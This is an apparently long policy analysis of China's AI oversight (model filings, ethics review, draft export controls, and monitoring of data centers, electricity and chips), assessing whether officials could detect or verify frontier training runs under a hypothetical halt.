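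In June 2024 the public list included DeepSeek, but nothing in the entry distinguished it from hundreds of others.

A CAC official with the full dossier would have known more, but not about the models that made DeepSeek famous. If the review took the usual two to five months, DeepSeek submitted the dossier between January and April 2024, so it almost certainly did not describe V3, which came out that December.

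When V3 and R1 appeared, the official would have gained only a name to look up from the filings. The public lists had no separate entry for R1's training run, which a 10²⁴ ceiling would have banned. If DeepSeek had notified the CAC of the change, the notice would have arrived after the training was over.

Pi and colleagues count a second DeepSeek algorithm filing by November 2025 but do not give its date. DeepSeek may have filed it in response to R1's success, or as a separate filing for technology it supplies to businesses, as Baidu did for ERNIE. In the second case, the filing would record a new kind of customer, not a new model.

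An official would not have learned of DeepSeek's abilities from the filings either. The CAC's testers could have used the chatbot DeepSeek submitted in 2024, but their tests concentrate on forbidden content, so they would have had little reason to check how well it did mathematics. They also could not have known that its successor would rival leading American models within a year.

### The 2026 campaign against unfiled services

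The record is also incomplete because some companies do not file. In April 2026 the CAC began a *Qinglang* (清朗, "clear and bright") campaign against abuses in AI applications. Zhu and Lü report that failure to file or register was one priority of the first phase, in which officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products.

At the end of April the CAC had 868 model filings and 530 application registrations on record, so officials acted against about ten times as many products as had completed either procedure. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the 14,000 products they acted against include some that broke other rules, and Zhu and Lü do not say how many were merely unfiled or what happened to them. Still, the campaign suggests that many companies had been ignoring the duty or had misunderstood it.

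Some companies honestly misunderstood the filing rules. Zhu and Lü describe one that added a question-and-answer function to its product by connecting it to a model that already had a filing, and assumed that the model's filing was enough. Local inspectors told the company to complete the procedure for its own product.

A less honest company can easily avoid the harder procedure by retraining a filed model extensively and presenting the result as a simple connection to the original, which requires only registration. Zhu and Lü warn against this and, because the rules set no numerical limit on how much fine-tuning turns a borrowed model into a new one, advise companies to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things and who controls it. An inspector who sees only the app would struggle to answer any of these questions.

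The campaign may have contributed to a rise in registrations and filings. The CAC's totals imply about 24 new registrations a month from January to April 2026 and 112 a month in September and October. Model filings rose from 30 a month to about 66. Growing demand for AI products probably explains part of the increase, and the figures don't show how much is due to the campaign.

The enforcement cases provide very little evidence about compliance among companies that train large models. The company in Zhu and Lü's example had trained nothing. Officials were looking for things that the public can open, follow or buy, and a training run produces none of these until its developer releases the model. Even if every company complied with the filing duty, exempt activities would remain outside it. A company that wanted to break a halt would also have a good reason not to launch a product, and without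 one, this kind of search would not find it.

### What officials learn outside the forms

One objection is that Chinese officials also meet companies, ask questions and hear things that nobody writes down, so they may know far more about training than the filings show.

Some evidence supports this. Companies that file models deal repeatedly with local CAC offices, and this contact can continue after launch. DeepSeek and other companies also helped draft the 2025 standard alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response team. Such work gives engineers and officials plenty of chances to talk about other matters.

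Other parts of the state collect information that the CAC's published requirements leave out. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) lets companies that operate in the city claim subsidies for renting computing power to develop large models. They can apply themselves or through the company that rents them the chips, which uses a city platform for allocating computing. Shanghai officials can therefore learn who is renting computing power and from whom.

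Companies that want to raise money on the stock market have to disclose different facts. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* requires large-model developers that do not yet have much revenue to show that they have a technical lead. The evidence includes the scale and complexity of their models and their rankings in major evaluations over the past year. This evidence is more closely related to what a finished model can do than anything in the safety standard's 31 categories.

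Each of these channels has large gaps. Shanghai pays only for computing rented from unaffiliated companies, so a developer that trains on its own or its parent company's chips has nothing to claim. The stock exchange gets information only from companies that want a listing, and they have an interest in making their models look good. Tencent and ByteDance are not among the standard's listed drafters, although both probably have other ways to talk to the government. Even when companies do talk to regulators, the regulators may not understand what they are told, as ByteDance's reported difficulty in explaining its algorithms to the CAC suggests.

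None of these sources describes an official learning about a training run while it was in progress, though this quite likely happens. Few Chinese companies can afford a frontier run, most of them have public products and regular dealings with the CAC, and an official who wanted to know what Alibaba was training could call and ask. Officials may well learn through informal contact which of the largest and best-known developers are training, and perhaps where.

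Today a company has little reason to hide a large training run and some reason to publicize it, since a strong model attracts subsidies, investors and customers. Under a halt, the companies most tempted to continue would have the most to hide, and officials who phoned them would learn only what the companies wanted them to believe. Officials would need evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty, such as electricity readings and chip inventories.

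## Ethics review, safety testing and export registration

Model filing begins when a developer is ready to launch a service in China. Several newer rules and plans apply either to research before any product exists or to technology that leaves the country. Different agencies run them, and some are still proposals.

| Rule or plan | What triggers it | What the state receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
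| AI ethics review | Research with ethical risks, with extra review for a short high-risk list | A record of each high-risk project | Trial measures, issued April 1, 2026 |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | Nothing, since it addresses the state | Nothing | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| State Council testing plan | Not yet defined | Nothing yet | Announced June 29, 2026 |
| Export registration | Transfer of listed technology abroad | Exporter, recipient, country, technology, use and value | In force since October 16, 2026 |
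| Export bans and licenses for AI | The same technology, once the list is final | License applications | Draft of October 16, 2026 |

### Ethics review of AI research

On April 1, 2026, ten regulators released trial measures on the ethics review of AI. According to Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include “high-risk” activity list* (2026), the measures create a formal framework for assessing ethical risks in AI research and development, adapted from a general science and technology framework that China adopted in 2023. A laboratory can fall under ethics review before it has a product or customers, so the review can apply during training.

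Under the 2023 framework, a company, university or institute whose AI work involves ethically sensitive areas must set up its own review committee of at least seven people, some from outside the organization. Researchers submit a plan that covers the project's purpose, methods, staff, funding and risks. The committee approves the plan, asks for changes or rejects it.

Projects on a high-risk list go through a further round. After the committee approves such a project, the organization asks its local government or the ministry for its industry to arrange a review by at least five outside experts. It then enters the project in a national register. The 2023 list has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine, including brain implants and the creation of new species, and three concern AI:

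- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect human behavior, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

A draft of the AI measures in August 2025 repeated these three entries. If the high-risk list of April 2026 keeps them, the model's purpose determines whether a training run needs outside review, regardless of the run's size. Suppose three companies each plan a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. One is building a public chatbot, which could influence opinion, and another is building an autonomous system to control a chemical plant. Both would need review by outside experts. The third wants a model that helps its own engineers write code and design better AI. None of the three entries clearly covers that model, although it might be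 the most important one for a halt.

The 2023 rules also let authorities skip the outside expert review when another approval procedure already checks a project's ethics. A chatbot developer could cite its upcoming model filing to request this exemption. If the request were granted, a review after training would replace the one before it.

When the experts do review a project, Beijing learns early who the developer is and what it intends to do, which no CAC filing offers. But the developer appoints the committee that reviews the project first, and it writes the plan that all the reviewers use.

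### The Cybersecurity Law and the State Council's testing plan

In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under it, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Its main effect is to give ministries a mandate in national law that they can cite when writing more specific rules. The article imposes no duty on companies and contains no threshold for large models.

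The State Council, China's cabinet, discussed AI supervision again on June 29, 2026, at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. According to Xinhua's Chinese summary, *国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (2026), the cabinet called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for a safety supervision system that adapts as the technology changes and sorts AI by tier and category.

Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded two days later that "Beijing is getting ready to gate model releases." That may be right, but the cabinet's wording commits it to much less. The summary gives no threshold, deadline or responsible agency, and it leaves open whether testing would be compulsory or come before release. Certification can be a condition of sale, as it is for many electrical goods, or a label that a company buys to reassure its customers.

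Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the same meeting also called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and support for companies in frontier research. The cabinet therefore wants both closer supervision of AI and larger training runs.

The State Council discussed AI again on October 16. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026), the ministers called for stronger risk assessment and for measures graded by industry. If the tiers follow industries, a hospital's diagnostic tool would face strict testing and a shopping assistant light testing, even if both ran on the same model. A halt would need tiers based on the model itself, because a frontier model in training is not yet used in any industry. Neither meeting settled which kind of tier Beijing will choose.

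### From private meetings to a draft

Meanwhile, the Ministry of Commerce was working on a different way to control advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 8, 2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings where Chinese authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models and toughening penalties for the theft of AI technology. Concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the officials' wish to protect China's own.

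Reuters' sources largely agreed with one another but knew few details. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a commentary on the Reuters report, highlights their caveats that the limits might apply only to future models and that it was unclear when, or whether, they would take effect. The officials had raised the possibility of limiting both closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Transpacifica points out that withdrawing weights after release achieves little because copies are already online, so any limit on open models would have to apply before release.

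According to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported on July 21 that the ministry had asked companies about restricting transfers of important training data and foreign downloads of model weights. It also reported that officials were considering including these limits in the next revision of China's export catalogue. Reuters could not verify the report.

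On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a license. The list has been revised regularly since 2001. The 2020 revision added algorithms, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold.

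### How the tests for large models combine

Press accounts of the draft differ on when a large model needs a license. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a single rule for models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank in the world's top ten. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News mentions a ban on exporting models trained on sensitive national data, and possible restrictions on models with 2 trillion parameters or world-leading capability.

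Under Bloomberg's description, a hospital group that trains a 50-billion-parameter model on medical records classed as important data would not need a license unless it ranked in the top ten. The same would be true of a start-up that trains a 2.4-trillion-parameter model on public web pages.

Entry-by-entry readings of the draft support a stricter rule. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis from Jincheng Tongda, the law firm of Zhu and Lü, treats training data and model scale as separate entries. A model trained on important data needs a license because of its data. The core technology of a large model also needs one if the model meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level of capability. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) also reads the three tests as alternatives. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, quoted in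 ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), says the data rule applies to models of any size. On this reading, both the hospital group and the start-up would need licenses.

The main AI entries fit together as follows:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Large models of any size trained on "important data" | License, with exceptions |
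| Core technology of a large model that meets one of the three tests | License |
| AI agents above set levels of performance | License |
| AI agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems | Ban |
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | License |
| Design of advanced AI chips and some memory chips | License |

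Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Important data is a broader class that the CAC defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft would exempt a model if the important data in it is lawfully public. It would also exempt a model if important data makes up at most 0.1 percent of its training data, provided that the data does not substantially improve core research capabilities in its field, the developer takes security measures and the model does not reproduce the data. The rule would apply to the weights even if the data stays in China. An exporter would therefore have to know what data its model was trained on, and an official reviewing the application would have a reason to ask.

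### What the three tests would catch

The draft measures models by training compute in FLOP, which the CAC's published filing requirements don't mention. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same one the Biden administration used in 2023 and California later adopted, and ChinaTalk notes that the ministry spoke of following international practice. As of October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached that threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the export threshold and 20 times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a halt. A training run could therefore far exceed that ceiling without meeting the FLOP test in China's draft.

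The 2-trillion-parameter test covers more models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers in China have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals and often use a design called mixture of experts. Only a small part of such a model processes each piece of text, so even a very large one can take relatively little computing to train.

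The fourth model on ChinaTalk's list, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, is an example. By Alibaba's naming convention, it has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. The formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only active parameters for this kind of model. If Alibaba had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would be well above the parameter threshold but at less than a quarter of the FLOP threshold.

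A company could also avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, or by releasing a larger model before the catalogue becomes final, since the controls do not cover technology that is already public. But the trend is toward larger models. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The "global leading" test is the vaguest. A model qualifies if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations, and the draft's possible measures include overall performance, specialized skills, number of user calls, safety and training efficiency. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree. A model with modest capabilities could need a license because it ranked ninth for efficiency on a popular list. The test would miss a secret model because no public evaluation would include it.

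Jincheng Tongda reports that the draft instead tests agents on how well they plan, divide up tasks, cooperate with other agents, use tools and operate computer systems, and sets levels for the depth, accuracy and success of their work. These tests come closer to measuring dangerous capability than the CAC's safety standard does. Some AI entries don't concern capability. ChinaTalk found entries on software that detects AI-generated content and on China's minority languages, which reflect more traditional concerns of the Chinese state.

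### What counts as an export

A developer would need a license only when restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Under the ministry's definition, a developer that runs its model on servers in China and lets customers in Germany use it through an API, website or app exports nothing, because the customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. Light versions that run on a phone or laptop are also exempt, although Jincheng Tongda warns companies not to assume that every product labeled "on-device" qualifies.

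If the developer instead gives a German company the weights to run on its own machines, it needs a license, even if it keeps the intellectual property. The requirement also covers code and "key checkpoints", which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Copying the model to servers that the developer owns abroad also counts as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic license. It promises the same for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and computing centers that Chinese companies build and run abroad. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry describes automatic licensing as practically "即报即出", meaning the company may export as soon as it reports.

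The July meetings had raised the possibility of limits on open weights, but the October draft was far milder. Under its automatic license, officials would still learn of a covered open-weight model before its release, and a later rule could end automatic approval without changing the rest of the procedure.

Under rules that the two ministries issued in 2009, provinces decide on ordinary licenses. A company applies to its provincial commerce department, which examines the trade side while the province's science department examines the technology. They have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the company may negotiate with the foreign buyer, and it receives the license once the contract is signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek are headquartered in Hangzhou, so Zhejiang province would make the first decision on exporting their weights unless the central government changes the procedure for AI.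 Provincial officials who are proud of their local AI companies may judge a foreign deal differently from the ministry.

### Registration since October 16

The catalogue is a draft, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register the export on a commerce ministry website. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. The ministry says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk expects it to use the data when it decides what to license.

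The duty applies in four cases:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. A company authorizes foreign use of technology held in China, for example by licensing model weights.
3. The owner or controller of the technology becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry demands registration by a specific notice.

Exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16 also count. ChinaTalk traces the third case to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta signed a deal to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. Under the new rule, a similar company would have to report the sale beforehand.

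The export forms contain little about training. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the main items as the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. ChinaTalk adds the technology's catalogue code, its secrecy grade and, when a company exports without a contract, an explanation. The explanation may be meant to cover open-source releases and code that a company shares with its own foreign offices. The listed items don't include the number of chips, the training site or the FLOP total.

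Companies also decide for themselves whether they need to register. A developer near the threshold has to add up the computation it used to decide this, which gives it a reason to keep a figure that officials could later demand. But a company that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and keeps it in China does not have to register it.

Registration could give Beijing some information about training abroad. If a Chinese developer sent its code to a data center in Malaysia to train there, it might have to report the transfer, and the entry would show the country and the recipient. How often developers would have to report such transfers depends on whether the ministry counts a transfer within one company as "authorizing foreign use", which the four cases do not make clear.

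The first known users of the system were the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account affiliated with CCTV, wrote that both had completed registration. The English translation in ChinaTechNews adds that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official permission. In Chinese, IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports only that the companies completed the registration formalities, open-sourcing and the authorization of use abroad. It mentions no government license or approval, and the ministry had no license to grant under the new entries because they were still a draft.

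The post did not identify the models concerned, and neither company had replied to Reuters when the news appeared. Registration took at most six days, which fits the ministry's promise of speed, but this gives no evidence of how officials would treat a company whose export they disliked.

The comment period closed on November 15. Jincheng Tongda's analysis, published two days later and based on documents up to October 17, still treats the registration as binding and the catalogue as a proposal. The ministries had already changed some entries before publishing the proposed catalogue. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the text reflected many of the companies' concerns, so the thresholds may change again. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register but are not bound by the proposed bans and licenses.

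### Could filing cover dangerous capabilities?

The ministry justifies the controls partly with fears familiar from Western debates on AI safety. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, the ministry's spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and said that AI must remain under human control. But the draft restricts only exports, so a Chinese company may still develop the same technology and use it at home, where the CAC's tests concentrate on forbidden content.

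One proposal for closing this gap is to add tests for dangerous capabilities to model filing, which would need little new legal theory. Officials could use the test accounts they already receive to ask a model to find flaws in banking software or plan the synthesis of a toxin. The test questions come from a national standard, which a committee can revise without a new law. The CAC has expanded the system this way before, when it began face-to-face testing without an explicit legal basis. Transpacifica similarly argues that the government has "regulatory power at the ready" over open-weight models and has so far chosen not to use it.

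The argument is convincing on what the tests should cover but weaker on how officials would score them. The 2025 standard's pass mark of 90 percent makes sense for rude or politically awkward answers, where a few failures do limited harm. But a model that produced a working attack on a power grid in 5 percent of attempts would be dangerous, and it would still pass. Testers would also have to distinguish a model that cannot help an attacker from one that merely refuses. This distinction is crucial for open-weight models, because users can often train away the refusals quickly. Finding out what a model can do takes specialists in hacking or biology, and probably days of work per model. With so many filings to process, the CAC would have to limit such tests to a few of the strongest models, perhaps the top tier of the State Council's planned system.

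Timing is a more serious problem for a halt, because even better tests would come only at launch. To reach a model in training, Beijing would have to remove the exemption for research and internal use. The claim that no new legal theory is needed fails here, because a duty to wait for permission before training is a license under the Administrative Licensing Law. Ministries may not create licenses through their own rules, although the State Council can do so by regulation. The CAC has turned filing into something like a license for public services, but the companies involved wanted a filing number so they could reach customers. A laboratory that trains a model for its own use has no such reason to cooperate. The obstacle is therefore more political than legal. The State Council has the power to create a training license, but in June it asked for larger computing clusters.

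The ethics rules offer a simpler way to require review before training begins. The science ministry can revise the 2023 high-risk list, and a new entry for "training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP" would send every declared project of that size to outside experts. This would require no new procedure, and the experts could ask about chips and sites as part of the plan. They could object to a project, but the review was designed to judge research proposals and gives them no way to check whether the training run matches the plan they approved.

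## Oversight of data centers, chips and electricity

Outside experts who review a training plan can tell whether the developer follows it only if someone monitors the computers. Chinese officials know much more about data centers than is apparent from the CAC's filings, because a data center's owner must deal with separate offices for land, electricity and a network connection. The NDRC and its provincial counterparts review how much energy a new site will use. MIIT keeps a register of computing sites and has begun to connect it to live data. State-owned grid companies sell the electricity, and Beijing tells companies whether they may buy Nvidia's chips.

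Officials created these controls to save energy, fill empty server halls and help Chinese chipmakers. Most of them show where the computing capacity is, and a few also show how heavily it is used.

| Control | What it records | How often | Does it show what the chips are doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment filing | Owner, location, size and cost | Once, before construction | No |
| Energy review | Expected energy use each year | Once, with occasional checks | No |
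| Electricity meter | Power drawn by the site | Continuously | Only how busy the site is |
| MIIT register | Sites above 100 standard racks | Apparently every year | No |
| National survey of 2025 | Capacity, number of chips, share of Chinese chips | Once | No |
| MIIT automated monitoring | Capacity, workload and use | In real time, for part of the country | Only how busy the site is |
| Xiamen's city platform | Every card, and each customer's use by the hour | Daily | Partly, by customer but not by task |

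### Permission to build

A private company that wants to build a data center normally files the project with the local development and reform commission. The State Council's 2016 regulation on enterprise investment requires the filing to include the company's details and the project's location, size, content and total cost, so the state has a record of who owns the project and where it is.

Energy-conservation review (节能审查) is a stricter control. According to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025), a company may not start construction until its project has passed the review. The NDRC's current measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, added an evaluation of carbon emissions.

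Reviewers measure energy in tonnes of standard coal, a unit for comparing fuels. One tonne equals about 8,140 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so a site that draws 1 MW day and night uses about 1,080 tonnes a year. The draft *浙江省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* implements the 2025 measures in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, and divides the review work by project size. The loads and chip counts below are conversions that assume 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling.

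| Energy use per year (tonnes) | Steady load | Chips | Who reviews the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | 660 to 3,300 | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 3,300 to 6,600 | City |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 9.3 to 46 MW | 6,600 to 33,000 | City, on the province's behalf |
| 50,000 and above | Over 46 MW | Over 33,000 | Province |
| 500,000 and above, in "key fields" | Over about 190 MW | Over about 135,000 | NDRC |

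For the last row, the draft converts electricity to coal equivalent at whichever rate gives the higher total. The higher rate, about 0.3 kg of coal per kWh, counts the fuel a power station burns. The draft leaves the definition of "key fields" to national rules, so it is unclear whether the largest data centers would need review in Beijing.

Installing new chips in an existing building can also count as a project. The Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) treats a project that only buys equipment as started once the equipment has arrived and installation has begun. It also bars owners from operating a finished project that skipped the energy conservation review, which gives officials grounds to close an unreviewed site.

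But for conversions, the Zhejiang draft counts only the increase in energy use. Suppose a company replaces ordinary servers that drew 8 MW with 5,000 AI chips that draw 7 MW. Energy use falls, so the project is below every threshold, yet the site can now complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

Checks after construction are fairly light. In the last quarter of 2025 the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission checked a random sample of projects for compliance with the energy review, including two data centers and a China Unicom telecom hub. It carried out all three of these checks online and found no violations. MIIT's inspections begin with a self-check by the company, according to the ministry's 2024 handbook for inspectors, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*. They focus on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. An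 official who knows that a 46 MW site has a PUE of 1.3 can work out that the computers draw about 35 MW, but can't tell from this what they are computing.

Shanghai's 2026 notice on energy inspections covers computing facilities of 800 standard racks or more. A standard rack draws 2.5 kW, so the threshold is about 2 MW, enough to power roughly 1,400 AI chips.

### Steering data centers west

Beijing also tries to decide where data centers go. Its "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) program, begun in 2022, directs new sites to a set of national hubs, several of them in western and northern provinces with cheap land and plentiful wind and solar power.

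*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a government plan for greener data centers, strengthened the program. It gives the hubs priority for new large data centers and set a target of placing at least 60 percent of new computing capacity there by the end of 2025. Cities whose existing centers use less than half their racks should, in principle, not plan new large ones. The plan also encourages owners to move work that can tolerate delay to the western hubs. Training can tolerate delay because no customer is waiting for an answer.

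As a result, Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 125,000 PFLOPS of computing power, 96 percent of it for AI, according to a newspaper article by Lian Peng (2026). One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, so the AI share equals roughly 120,000 of those chips. The hubs make inspection easier by concentrating large sites in a few places. But the words "first" and "in principle" leave room for exceptions, and many existing centers are in the east.

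Any large site also needs a grid connection. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Grid, supply most of the country, so the state can find out how much power a site has requested and how much it uses. It is less clear whether the ministries that follow AI receive those figures, or whether anyone compares them with the number of chips the owner has reported.

### Counting the country's computing power

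MIIT's main record is a register on its China Computing Power Platform (中国算力平台). In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told operators to enter every data center with more than 100 standard racks in the register and to update the figures for 2024 (*关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). That threshold equals about 250 kW, or 180 AI chips, far below the level at which Zhejiang's counties begin energy reviews.

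Three months later the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ran a second count. The Shanghai commission passed the order on to local companies in a notice dated April 17, 2025, and gave them until April 22 to report. The survey covered sites that were running, under construction or planned. Companies had to report their computing capacity, the share of racks in use, the number of chips and the share of chips made in China, all as of midnight on March 31.

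This survey probably gave Beijing its best single picture of the country's AI hardware, but the companies filled in the forms themselves. The notice makes them responsible for the data, warns against false entries and states that errors will be traced to their source. It also forbids companies to disclose the survey data to any outside institution or person, so Beijing evidently regards it as sensitive.

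MIIT has been moving from surveys, which cannot detect a training run that begins after the count, to live data. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu Yanran, 2025) reported that the first ten provincial platforms had joined the national one in August 2025. In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring of all 31 provinces and the most important computing companies by the end of the year, according to China Central Television's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026). The order also calls for better checks on data quality, which suggests that the ministry does not fully trust the data it receives.

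By June 2026 the system covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72 percent of China's AI computing capacity. The remaining 28 percent equals the capacity of more than 500,000 H100 chips, if the official figures use the same number format as the H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A separate MIIT program connects computing centers so that customers can rent spare capacity anywhere. The ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) aims to link the "public" computing power of the leading companies by 2026, which apparently means capacity that owners offer to others. According to a 2026 notice from Shanghai's industry and telecom regulators, the network's national hub already exists and gives each computing resource a unique identifying code. A government policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for faster work on a national platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power.

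Joining a city's computing power platform can be voluntary. In *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Data Bureau and the city's telecom regulator invited suppliers of computing power to apply. Those that join must connect to the platform and report the type and scale of their resources, and in return they can find customers through it. A company that uses all its chips for its own models has little to gain from joining.

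### What one city's platform collects

The port city of Xiamen asks for much more detail than the national surveys. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a technical manual for the city's computing platform, lists the data that each computing center must send every day:

- every AI card, with its brand, model, rated speed and server
- every customer, with its industry and company registration code
- the computing power each customer rents, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips
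- each customer's use of the chips, their memory and the network, hour by hour.

Centers also send the customer's contract, with its value, its start and end dates and the intended use.

An official could use these records to estimate the size of a run without asking the developer. A customer that rents 1,000 PFLOPS of Nvidia capacity and runs it around the clock at 35 percent of peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP a day and pass 10²⁴ in 33 days. The official would have to guess the 35 percent, because the usual measure of chip use tracks how much of the time a chip is working, not how close it comes to full speed. The manual also does not specify the number format behind a card's rated speed, and the format can change the rated speed by a factor of two or more.

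Hourly data can help officials guess what a customer's chips are doing. In the manual's invented example, one customer's chips are 95 percent busy at ten in the morning and 45 percent busy at midnight, which fits a service that people use during the day. A training run normally keeps its chips busy all night. Some other jobs do too, such as processing a large archive of documents, so steady use gives officials a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the customer is training a model.

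The contract records should contain the answers to those questions, but the manual lists only 13 codes for the intended use, including smart transport, smart healthcare and smart agriculture. None is for training a model. A developer would have to choose the nearest industry or describe the use in a free-text field.

The manual applies only to "public" resource pools in Xiamen, and centers may send less data than it asks for. Still, its sample data include pools named after Baidu, so the designers apparently expected large private companies to report. If MIIT required the same data from every large site in the country, officials would know fairly well where the computing is and have some evidence of whether a training run is in progress.

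### Who owns the machines

The owner of a data center is often not the developer who trains models there. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips for a few months. Officials who want to know about a training run need to identify the renter, but most of their records list the building's owner.

State telecom operators are among the largest data center owners. China Mobile runs one in Qingyang, a hub city in Gansu province. Local governments finance or subsidize other centers. Hohhot spends 50 million yuan a year on "computing vouchers" that lower customers' costs, according to Lian. A city that subsidizes computing this way can ask who the customers are. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run private clouds, and some developers also have their own clusters.

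The site list for Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections shows how mixed data center ownership is within one city. It includes several centers run by GDS, a private company that rents out data center space, and three buildings run by Baosight, a software company that belongs to a state-owned steel group. It also lists Tencent's AI computing center for the Yangtze River Delta under the name of its operator, Shanghai Longrui Information Technology. An official with only the operator's name would have to know of its connection to Tencent.

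A company's own cluster is easier to trace to a developer than a rented one, since the owner and the user are the same, but it is harder to monitor because it has no rental contracts, no customers to report and no need for a platform that finds tenants. The owner still has to pass energy review and enter the site in MIIT's register. After that, officials learn what the company does there only if it joins the automated monitoring as one of the "key" companies, or if they ask.

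### Beijing's guidance on Nvidia chips

Chinese officials also learn about computing by controlling who may buy foreign chips. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. Beijing then limited purchases itself, mostly through private instructions to companies that became public through press reports with unnamed sources.

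The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that in early January officials told companies to stop buying H200s for the time being. A few days later they told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories, and that companies should buy only when "necessary", which they did not define. According to another report from the same week, Beijing planned to allow commercial purchases but bar the military, government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from buying the chips.

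In May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that the companies held off buying after guidance from Beijing. One reported worry was that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they must pass through American territory on the way to China.

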